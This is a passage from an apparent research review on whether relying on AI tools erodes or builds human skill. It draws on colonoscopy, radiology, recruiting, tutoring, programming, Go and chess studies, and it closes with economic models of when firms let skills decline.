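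The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% on days without it but lower than the 28.4% from before anyone had the software, though the second difference could be due to chance. One interpretation is that the doctors had become worse at looking and the AI made up only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues add that this might have happened in other trials too. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, comparing the same doctors' results with and without it will exaggerate the benefit. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that to know whether this happened, one would have to examine each trial's design, including whether the doctors in its comparison group had used AI.

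The other interpretation is that something else changed between the autumn and the winter. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain why the doctors found fewer on every kind of day.

There is reason to suspect this because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The later patients without AI were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for those reasons.

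The extra work could also have affected the doctors, since a doctor with more patients may inspect each bowel more quickly and miss more, with or without AI. Zhou notes that the study has no data on how long the inspections took. She adds that it isn't clear whether the trial had randomised all the later patients in the comparison, and that the doctors' detection rates were below the current American target of 35%.

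Some of the study's results suggest that the drop was uneven. The rate fell by 15.1 percentage points for the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%. For the 14 male doctors it fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. It also fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The groups are small, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the men and the women. But much of the overall decline came from a few doctors, so 6 points may be a poor estimate of AI's effect on a typical doctor.

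The finding is also less alarming for patients than the headline figure suggests. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They found cancer in six of the earlier patients and eight of the later ones. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they show no sign of it.

### Lost ability or less attention

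Even if the decline was real and AI caused it, it might not be de-skilling in the sense of losing an ability through disuse. The doctors had decades of experience, had used the software for only about three months, and performed nearly half of their colonoscopies in that time without it. It would be surprising if their ability to recognise an adenoma had faded so much.

A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and others (2022), in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when detection software was on. Someone used to waiting for the software's marker might keep waiting out of habit when the software is off. The eye-tracking study can't confirm this, because it measured what people did while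 the software was running.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. They think doctors may practise vigilance less but put the attention they save into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths they find. They call this skill reallocation and argue that it is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure those other skills, so it provides no evidence that they improved.

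In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials. They also compared their result with aviation, where they said excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. But the 747 pilots kept their manual skills better than their cognitive skills, which suggests a different comparison. If the decline in Poland was in attention, the pilots whose minds wandered may be the closer parallel.

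### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Six of the doctors were experienced, meaning they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study began.

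The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was significant. Three of the six found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning, and three more often. The seven less experienced doctors also showed no significant change between the first and last phases, though time and further training could have improved their results anyway.

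| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| When the later colonoscopies took place | On AI-free days, while doctors used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| Detection rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
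| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Polish odds ratio adjusts for the patients' age and sex, while the Norwegian one adjusts only for which doctor performed the examination, so the two are not directly comparable. Converting their intervals back into detection rates still shows roughly what each study excludes. Starting from about 28%, the Polish interval is compatible with a fall to between 17% and 26%. The Norwegian interval is compatible with anything from a fall to 23% to a rise to 31%.

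The Norwegian study is good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the 6 points reported from Poland, but a loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both studies. The difference between their odds ratios could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from their intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07.

If the difference is real, the timing may explain it. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and performed an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If AI had made them less attentive, they would have had time to recover, and the average for the whole phase would mostly hide a bad first few weeks. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that de-skilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That might be little help to a hospital that uses AI every day, because if the system failed, its doctors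 would have to work without it immediately, before they had time to recover.

Another study fits this explanation less well. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and others (2026) found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after they began using it, and that the doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept improving. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a modest loss of skill.

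The difference in results may be due as much to what the researchers counted as to when they counted it. Detection software mainly helps doctors find very small growths. If doctors who get used to it become worse at noticing very small growths in particular, the Polish measure would show a decline, but the Norwegian one, which excludes everything under 5 millimetres, would not. This would also explain why the Polish doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before.

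Another reason not to rely too heavily on the Norwegian result is that the AI did not measurably improve the experienced doctors' performance even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some found its sound signal disturbing and that experienced doctors may be reluctant to use a tool intended to help them perform better. People who pay little attention to a tool have no reason to lose skill because of it. The study may therefore show only that doctors who don't rely on AI keep their skills.

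Neither study followed a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. A trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then test them all without it. For now, a small or temporary decline in doctors' ability to find adenomas seems more likely than a large and lasting one, but this conclusion is based on 25 experienced doctors and could be wrong.

### Evidence from radiology

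Large trials of AI support for radiologists looking for cancer mostly measure how well the radiologists work with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the work of reading the images fell by 44%. Radiologists therefore read far fewer images, and having less practice could weaken their skill over the years, although the trial did not test this.

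Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment by Du-Crow and others (2020), in which people detected fewer abnormalities when they expected AI support. As in the eye-tracking study, this is an effect on how hard people look while they think they have help. It doesn't show that they would be worse at detecting abnormalities after losing that help.

Of the nine studies that Sánchez appraises in detail, only the Polish one tested doctors without AI after they had been using it. He classifies its result as a signal rather than an established finding because it rests on a single before-and-after comparison. His selection was not meant to be exhaustive and doesn't include the Norwegian study, so it doesn't rule out that radiologists have been tested this way.

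### The skill of choosing

The colonoscopy and mammography tools are descriptive and recommend no treatment. Budzyń and colleagues write that people tend to over-rely on the "recommendations" of decision support, but the software in their study made none. The doctors in Norway didn't have the version that classifies what it finds. The skill at risk in these studies is perception, and we can learn little from even a large decline in it about whether a doctor whose software recommends "start antibiotics" every day forgets how to choose a treatment.

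There is very little direct evidence about choosing. In the most relevant study of experienced professionals, *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. Most had at least several years of experience, and some had more than twenty. They used chatbots and other AI tools to write job descriptions, draft interview questions, summarise interviews and screen applicants.

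Some of these tools came close to making the choice. A senior recruiter with ten years of experience said that she could take the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved and move them to the next stage "almost blindly". Another no longer double-checked the applicants that her company's system had filtered out. Nearly all the recruiters still felt they made the decisions. Surati and colleagues think the recruiters underestimated the AI's influence, because it had often written the criteria and summarised the evidence before they began to choose.

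Surati and colleagues conclude that the recruiters were losing skills, but much of what they report falls short of showing this. A chief executive who had got used to AI summaries said of reading résumés by hand, "I'm not going to read that." She was reluctant to read them, but might still do it well if she had to. A recruitment director complained that his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that one item didn't belong in it, but a competent person can also fail to check something on a busy day. The recruiter who most clearly feared being unable to work without ChatGPT had only one year of experience and may never have had the skill.

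Others described skills they had kept or gained. One recruiter with 13 years of experience still searched for candidates by hand because this gave her better results than the AI did. Another had learned to write spreadsheet formulas with a chatbot's help and could now write some of them alone. Several said they now relied more on gut feeling, because applicants were using AI to polish their résumés, which made the résumés hard to trust. These recruiters were still choosing, perhaps more than before, though judging people by whether they seem to fit in is not obviously a skill an employer should want to preserve.

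The interviews help show how experienced people come to hand over parts of a decision, but they can't show how much skill anyone lost, because nobody tested the recruiters without AI or compared them with recruiters who had never used it. The sample may not be typical. Surati and colleagues wrote to 560 people, interviewed 19 of them, and found three more interviewees through personal contacts. They also worded their question about de-skilling to make losing skills seem normal, which may have made people more honest but also more likely to agree.

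None of the studies of recruiters, judges and physicians described earlier tested how well people choose alone after months or years of recommendations. The closest evidence comes from the 747 pilots, many of whom struggled to decide on the next navigational step, which is a kind of choice, after years of letting a computer do it. Together with the greater loss of cognitive skills in laboratory studies, this makes it plausible that people can forget how to choose, but it doesn't show whether reading and approving a recommendation is enough practice to prevent that.

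### What surveys of worry measure

Many professionals believe that AI threatens their skills, and surveys measure this belief well. In a survey of American health-care workers reported by Scientific American, most physicians and nurses were worried about this. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey, covers perceptions of the risk in a branch of lung medicine that is beginning to use AI to find nodules and guide instruments through the airways. Such answers can help a hospital decide which skills to test, since doctors know which parts of their work they have stopped doing.

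Worries about deskilling are poor evidence that anyone has become less skilled. A worried doctor may be thinking of her colleagues, of students, or of what could happen in ten years, and she may have read about the Polish study in the news. People's sense of their own practice can also mislead them in either direction. The pilots who said they rarely flew by hand could still do it, while the accountants had lost routine skills over years in which nothing in their work revealed the loss.

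## What happens to people who learn with the tool

A doctor who starts her career at a hospital where the software already displays "start antibiotics" may never learn to choose a treatment, whereas the accountants who forgot their routine work had once known it. This never-skilling is harder to notice than de-skilling because she has no earlier performance to compare with. With the software on, she may do as well as a colleague with twenty years' experience. If she does much worse than he does with it off, that may only be because she is new, so the fair comparison is with beginners who trained without it. The less experienced endoscopists in Norway, for example, did no worse after giving up AI, but nobody knows how much they would have improved without it.

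Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which lasts after the practice ends. Someone can perform well in practice but learn little. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that practice often produces more durable learning when it feels harder, which is known as "desirable difficulties". A tool that makes practice easier could therefore reduce how much people learn from it.

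But difficulty doesn't always help. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which some of the 329 students got specific directions for improving their work and others got only questions to make them reflect. Those who got directions had nearly three times the odds of revising their work. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. So a recommendation might do a beginner's thinking for her, or it might get her past a point where she would otherwise have learned nothing.

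### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute practice sessions on different topics, according to The Hechinger Report. Teachers first reviewed a lesson the class had already had, then the students practised, and then they took a test without AI. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with a GPT-4 chatbot that could give answers, with a tutor built on the same model that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or without AI.

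| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that could give answers | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative. If students without AI averaged 60 points on the exam, a score 17% lower would be about 50.

The students with the ordinary chatbot ended up worse at mathematics than they would have been without it. Bastani and colleagues think they used it as a "crutch" during practice. In surveys, the students said they didn't think it had made them learn less. They had seen their practice scores go up and had no way of knowing how they would have done on the exam otherwise.

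The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did not do measurably better on the exam than students who had practised without AI. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but there is no evidence that students learned more with them than through ordinary practice. Fan also warns that failing to detect a loss does not establish that there was none.

Four sessions can't show what happens over years of schooling. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows students on a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Nobody assigned the students to use or avoid AI, so the study compares problems that a chatbot can easily solve with problems it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on the problems that AI could do. Their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell,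 while their unsupervised scores rose. If students had just become weaker, or the problems harder, both scores should have fallen.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people learning something new at work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

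The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, a significant difference (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, and nobody with AI did.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors while working and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Programmers also need to be able to find errors to check code that an AI has written, so those who relied on the assistant had become less able to tell when it was wrong.

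Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
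| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI. Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, so understanding the code took them little extra time.

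The study doesn't establish that asking for explanations helps people learn. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious to begin with. Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), makes no causal claim about the patterns. Participants also took the quiz straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted.

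Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been writing code for at least seven years. They were beginners only at Trio. Someone just learning to program has less knowledge to help them understand what the assistant writes, and might lose more. They might also benefit more from an explanation, because they would be more likely to get stuck without one.

### When recommendations teach

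Suggested replies and best moves are prescriptive outputs, because they name what to say or play. Some evidence suggests that people who got used to such recommendations were better afterwards than before, so following them may not always prevent learning.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during conversations with customers. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents improved both the speed and quality of their work.

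The researchers could see how the agents did without the assistant when it broke down. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that agents who had used it kept some of their gains, and that the less experienced ones had begun to communicate more like the stronger ones. These agents seem to have learned some skills from the assistant, although the information scientist Kevin Crowston told Scientific American that people who perform well with AI are "basically borrowing skills" from it.

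The outages make it likely that the suggestions taught agents something, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much. A trial would give stronger evidence, because the outages were interruptions at a single firm, not a planned test of what agents retained, and agents also improve with ordinary experience.

The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. This resembles the variant of Huang and Vishnoi's model in which an AI's answers pull a person's skill towards the AI's level, even if the person was more skilled to begin with. But the agents' work got worse while they had the assistant, so its quality may have recovered as soon as they ignored the assistant.

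Professional Go players learned from a much better tool. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AI started beating the champions. The players made these moves in their own games, without a program's advice.

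Memorising what the programs do may explain part of the players' improvement, though knowing good openings is itself part of skill at Go. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves and found that professionals improved most early in the game, where positions recur often enough for players to prepare them at home. Their moves also became more like the AI's. But Shin and colleagues found that players made more moves that nobody had played before, and that these new moves became associated with better decisions.

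Both studies measure quality with the same kind of program that players now learn from, so imitating a program raises the score almost by definition. This is not a serious problem, because the programs beat every human player. The lack of a comparison group matters less than it did in the Polish colonoscopy study, because a sudden rise in quality after staying level for 66 years is unlikely to be a coincidence.

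Chess computers went on sale in the West in the late 1970s, but a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game*. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to estimate the computers' effect, with data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Players with access to the computers improved, particularly because human training partners were scarce. They did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers didn't make those mistakes.

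This is weaker evidence about recommendations than the Go studies, because a chess computer of that time served mainly as an opponent. A player who practised against one had to find every move himself, so he got more practice at choosing, whereas a doctor whose system displays "start antibiotics" gets less.

Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, they were still 3.9 percentage points ahead, though this smaller gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

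Some of the first gap may come from cheating, since students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules on that test. Excluding them cuts the effect roughly in half, from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. But a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group also wrote somewhat better essays without help. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, so the losses among Bastani's students and the Trio programmers are not typical. That average may be too favourable, because many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, and Fan cites a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics teaching that found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

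### Trying first

Most of these studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why one group learned and another didn't. A 12-week experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gives better evidence of the cause, because its two groups used the same software with one difference.

The 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and played training games against a computer. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes the software they used. At important moments, the software alerted them that the position contained a best move, without naming it. After they moved, the software either confirmed that they had found the best move or named it and explained why it mattered. A randomly chosen half also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

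In this report's terms, the alert is descriptive and the button gives a prescription. But every player received prescriptions, because the software also showed the best moves they had missed. Players without the button saw these only after choosing their own move.

Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The difference remained in tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Players with the button asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 by the last. Asking for a move harmed learning when the position was hard but within the player's reach, and made little difference when it was trivial or far too difficult.

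The players with the button also played 24% fewer games, and many said using it made training less rewarding. Less practice probably explains only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this difference would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%, still well above 30%.

The experiment doesn't show that the button left anyone worse off than having no software. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that both groups learned more than players who didn't take part, although those players had not been randomly chosen and may have been less keen. The experiment also doesn't completely separate the effect of seeing the move early from that of controlling when to see it. Still, it is the best evidence here that people learn more from a recommendation when they see it after making their own attempt.

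People may not need to try a task themselves before seeing the tool's answer in order to learn from it. In the Trio experiment, the two programmers who had the assistant write their code and then asked about it got the highest scores. They apparently did the thinking afterwards. Two people are far too few to settle this, but a customer-support agent who reads a good reply before thinking of her own may learn from it in a similar way.

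### Reasons, feedback and time

Education researchers distinguish between asking for just enough help to continue and asking someone else to complete the next step. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), which reviews this work, also cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their own reasoning produced moderate improvements. This suggests that an explanation helps most when the learner has to work with it. The chess button gave players both each move and the idea behind it, but players who had the button still learned less.

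The undergraduates' conversations with ChatGPT suggest the same thing. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of those who used it as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work. The second group wrote essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but did slightly worse than those students a week later, when they wrote without help. The students who had worked with the AI kept a small lead on the later test. Like the programmers, the students chose how to use the AI, and the 9% were probably fewer than ten people.

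Contractor and Reyes review six experiments that provide better evidence. Each randomly steered some users of an AI tool towards doing more of the thinking themselves. In four, including Bastani's, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. Liu and colleagues also found that people who asked for hints persisted better than those who asked for answers, though participants chose for themselves which to ask for.

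Feedback may explain why the customer-support agents learned. Tsipursky suggests that an agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can try again with the next one, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no study has compared the two directly. It fits a trial Fan describes, in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation.

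A doctor gets much worse feedback than a chess player or a support agent. If she follows a recommendation to start antibiotics and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway. She would need the results of many similar cases to learn which choice was better, and if she follows software that recommends the same treatment for all of them, she has nothing to compare it with. A novice doctor could follow good advice for years and learn little about why it was good, or learn the software's mistakes as correct practice.

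The time people spend also matters. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most students used the full 35 minutes with or without AI, and those with AI spent a larger share of it reading. On the mathematics platform, students finished sooner. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss in exam scores occurred mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. A hospital that buys software to save its trainees' time may therefore get less learning than an experiment with a fixed study period would suggest.

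The prospect of having to perform without a tool helps people only if they can resist relying on it in the meantime. Go professionals know they will have to play without a program, which gives them a strong reason to understand its moves instead of just admiring them. But half of the Trio programmers relied on the assistant for code or error-fixing even though they knew a quiz was coming. The chess players with the button also knew they would have to play without it. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on", yet the group's requests for help kept rising. The button harmed more motivated players less, but it harmed stronger players as much as weaker ones.

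### Who learns from good advice

The least experienced people do not always learn most from the tool. They gained most among the support agents, but in an experiment by Autor and others (2026), which Contractor and Reyes cite, using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers and not that of junior ones. The seniors may have known enough to see why a draft was better than their own. Even someone who couldn't have written a polite reply to an angry customer can easily recognise a good one, but the merits of a patent claim are harder to see. The merits of a treatment choice seem similarly hard to see, which is a reason to worry about junior doctors in particular, though nobody has yet run the same experiment with them.

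## Why people and firms may let skill run down

A skill needs practice, just as a building needs maintenance. When a doctor practices by working out a treatment herself, although software would choose better, she spends time on it and her patient may get a worse treatment. Economists call anything that requires a sacrifice now and brings a return later *capital*, and it often makes sense to let capital run down. A firm that will soon close a warehouse stops repairing the roof. A person or a firm may let a skill decline for the same reason, knowing what they will lose.

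### The case for letting go

Societies have dropped many skills once tools replaced them. *Communications of the ACM* mentions archers displaced by gunpowder, scribes by the printing press, and secretaries by personal computers. Many of these people suffered, but hardly anyone now thinks armies should have kept their archers in practice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) also notes a long record of similar alarms about the effects of new technologies on people's minds.

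Delegating a decision frees time for other work. A doctor who no longer practises choosing antibiotics can see more patients or learn something that software does badly. Caosun and Aral (2026) are mostly pessimistic about skill in *The Augmentation Trap*, but they accept that a programmer who delegates routine coding may lose fluency in a programming language while getting better at designing systems or evaluating the AI's work.

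Practicing on real cases also leads to worse decisions when the software is better than the person. Suppose software picks the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100 and a doctor picks it for 70. For every ten patients she treats without the software to stay in practice, on average one more misses out on the best treatment than if she had used it, and patients might reasonably object to that.

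Lower skill requirements can also let more people do a job. In *Expertise*, the economists Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation on workers depends on which tasks it removes. Wages fall but people with less expertise can do the job if it removes the expert tasks, while wages rise but fewer people qualify if it removes the easy ones. Software that chooses antibiotics well might let a nurse in a remote clinic treat patients who would otherwise wait days for a doctor. More patients would then get the right antibiotic, even though fewer people would know how to choose one.

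This argument is strong for skills that nobody needs any more, but weaker for skills that people need to supervise the tool. Firing a musket doesn't require skill in archery, but noticing that a recommended treatment is wrong can require knowing how to choose treatments. Kevin Crowston told Communications of the ACM that society should treat some skills as "non-negotiable", such as verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should pay to keep a more specialised skill that its doctors rarely use.

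### What practice is worth

In an example with invented figures, a firm makes 1,000 decisions a year, and each error costs it 1,000. Its AI is right 95% of the time and a practised employee 90%. To keep its staff in practice, the firm has them decide 100 of the cases alone. They make 10 errors, and the AI would have made 5, so the practice costs the firm 5,000 a year.

In return, the staff do better on another 20 decisions a year, which they make when the AI is down. Practised staff get 2 of these wrong. Unpractised staff, who are right 80% of the time, would get 4 wrong, so practice saves 2,000. The staff also check the 900 decisions that the AI still makes, 45 of which are wrong. Practised staff catch 30% of these errors and unpractised staff catch 10%, so practice prevents 9 more errors and saves 9,000.

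Now suppose the firm buys a better AI that is right 99% of the time, and nothing else changes.

| Effect of practice per year (invented figures) | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors in the 100 practice cases | −5,000 | −9,000 |
| Fewer errors when the AI is down | +2,000 | +2,000 |
| More AI errors caught | +9,000 | +1,800 |
| Net gain or loss | +6,000 | −5,200 |

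Practice is worthwhile with the weaker AI but not with the stronger one. It breaks even when the AI is right about 97% of the time. The table omits the half an error that unpractised staff would have caught in the 100 practice cases with the weaker AI, but including it would make little difference.

Most of the value of the retained skill came from catching the AI's errors. Only 2,000 of the 11,000 saved came from handling breakdowns, although people often defend practice as insurance against them. A better AI gives the firm less reason to pay for practice, because each practice case costs more and there are fewer errors to catch.

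High stakes alone don't change the firm's choice, because if every error cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, every figure in the table would be ten times as large. The choice depends more on whether errors during a breakdown cost more than other errors. If they cost ten times as much, practice would save 20,000 in breakdowns and would be worthwhile even with the better AI. Errors may be that much more costly when an aircraft's automation fails in bad weather.

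The example's weakest assumption is that practice makes people better at catching errors. If practice raised the share they caught from 10% to only 15%, it would no longer be worthwhile even with the weaker AI. The example also assumes that practised staff never overrule the AI when it is right, as the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues often did. If practice made staff confident enough to wrongly overrule just 1% of the AI's 855 correct decisions, they would add between 8 and 9 errors, cancelling nearly all the benefit of preventing 9.

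Some field experiments suggest that human judgment can be worth paying for. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes two. In one, by Kesavan and others (2025), an American chain of car-parts shops let people adjust the forecasts used by its stock-ordering algorithm, which raised profits by 4.92% on average. People helped most with high-margin products and those with little sales history. In the other, by Wang and others (2025), people evaluating loans improved on the algorithm when they used inconsistencies in its output to decide when to overrule it. But as the paper describes them, neither experiment compared people who had kept in practice with people who hadn't.

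A better AI may also lead people to check less, as in Dell'Acqua's model. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a similar model, in which output can fall as an unreliable AI improves but rises again beyond a certain level of ability. If the firm's staff checked less carefully after the upgrade, the value of their skill would fall faster than in the table, and the firm could lose some of the gain it hoped for from the new AI.

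### Managers who leave before the loss

The firm in the example compares costs and savings within a single year. In practice, the gain from using AI usually comes immediately and the loss of skill comes later, so the choice depends on how much the decision-maker cares about later years. Caosun and Aral model this choice.

Let s be a worker's skill, where 1 is the most she could achieve, and let u be how intensively she uses AI, from 0 for never to 1 for all her work. Her skill changes according to

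rate of change of s = κ[(1 − u) − s].

Skill therefore settles at 1 − u. Someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill. The rate κ sets how fast skill changes. Caosun and Aral mostly use 0.3 per year, so a worker who stopped using AI would regain half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years.

Her output is

(1 − u)s + (α + βs − γu)u.

The first part is what she produces herself. In the second part, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much its contribution grows with the user's skill, and γ accounts for people handing over the easiest tasks first, so that each further task adds less. If all three equal 1, the formula simplifies to s + u(1 − u).

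Whoever sets u wants the highest total output over time, but gives less weight to later years. If δ is the rate at which they discount the future, their best choice in this simple case is

u = δ/[2(δ + κ)].

Impatient people choose to use more AI. Caosun and Aral use a δ of 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay for three years. With these values, the formulas give the following results.

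| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value to the worker | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

When the worker decides, her output stays above its pre-AI level for about seven years and then falls slightly below it permanently. She knows this and still prefers it because she values the early gains more than the later loss. When the manager decides, output falls below its pre-AI level after about four and a half years, by which time he has left. In that case, the worker is a little worse off than if nobody had introduced AI. Caosun and Aral call this an *augmentation trap*.

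The loss in this case is tiny, but it grows if her skill is useful to her outside the job. A software engineer in a city with many employers can use her coding ability to get another job, and the firm ignores this when it decides how much AI she should use. The firm may even welcome the decline in her skill, if Braverman was right that employers want workers with less bargaining power.

Caosun and Aral also find that workers can split permanently into two groups when the AI performs about equally well whoever uses it. Experienced workers use it little and reach their full potential, while beginners use it for everything and lose all their skill. A similar split occurs in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but here it can arise even though everyone foresees the consequences. The more impatient a manager is, the more skill a beginner needs to end up in the better group, so a small difference in the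 manager's planning horizon can decide whether the beginner becomes an expert.

The model assumes that using AI always reduces skill. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that this leaves out tools that teach, so their results don't apply to the Go professionals who learned from programs, and probably don't apply to the customer-support agents. The model also treats a worker's output as her own reward, though few people's pay follows their output closely. The conclusion that a well-informed person may accept a long-run loss depends less on these assumptions, because it requires only that the gains come early and the losses late. To test the claim about managers, Caosun and Aral suggest randomly assigning them bonuses for either short-term results or results over several years, then measuring how well their workers perform without AI.

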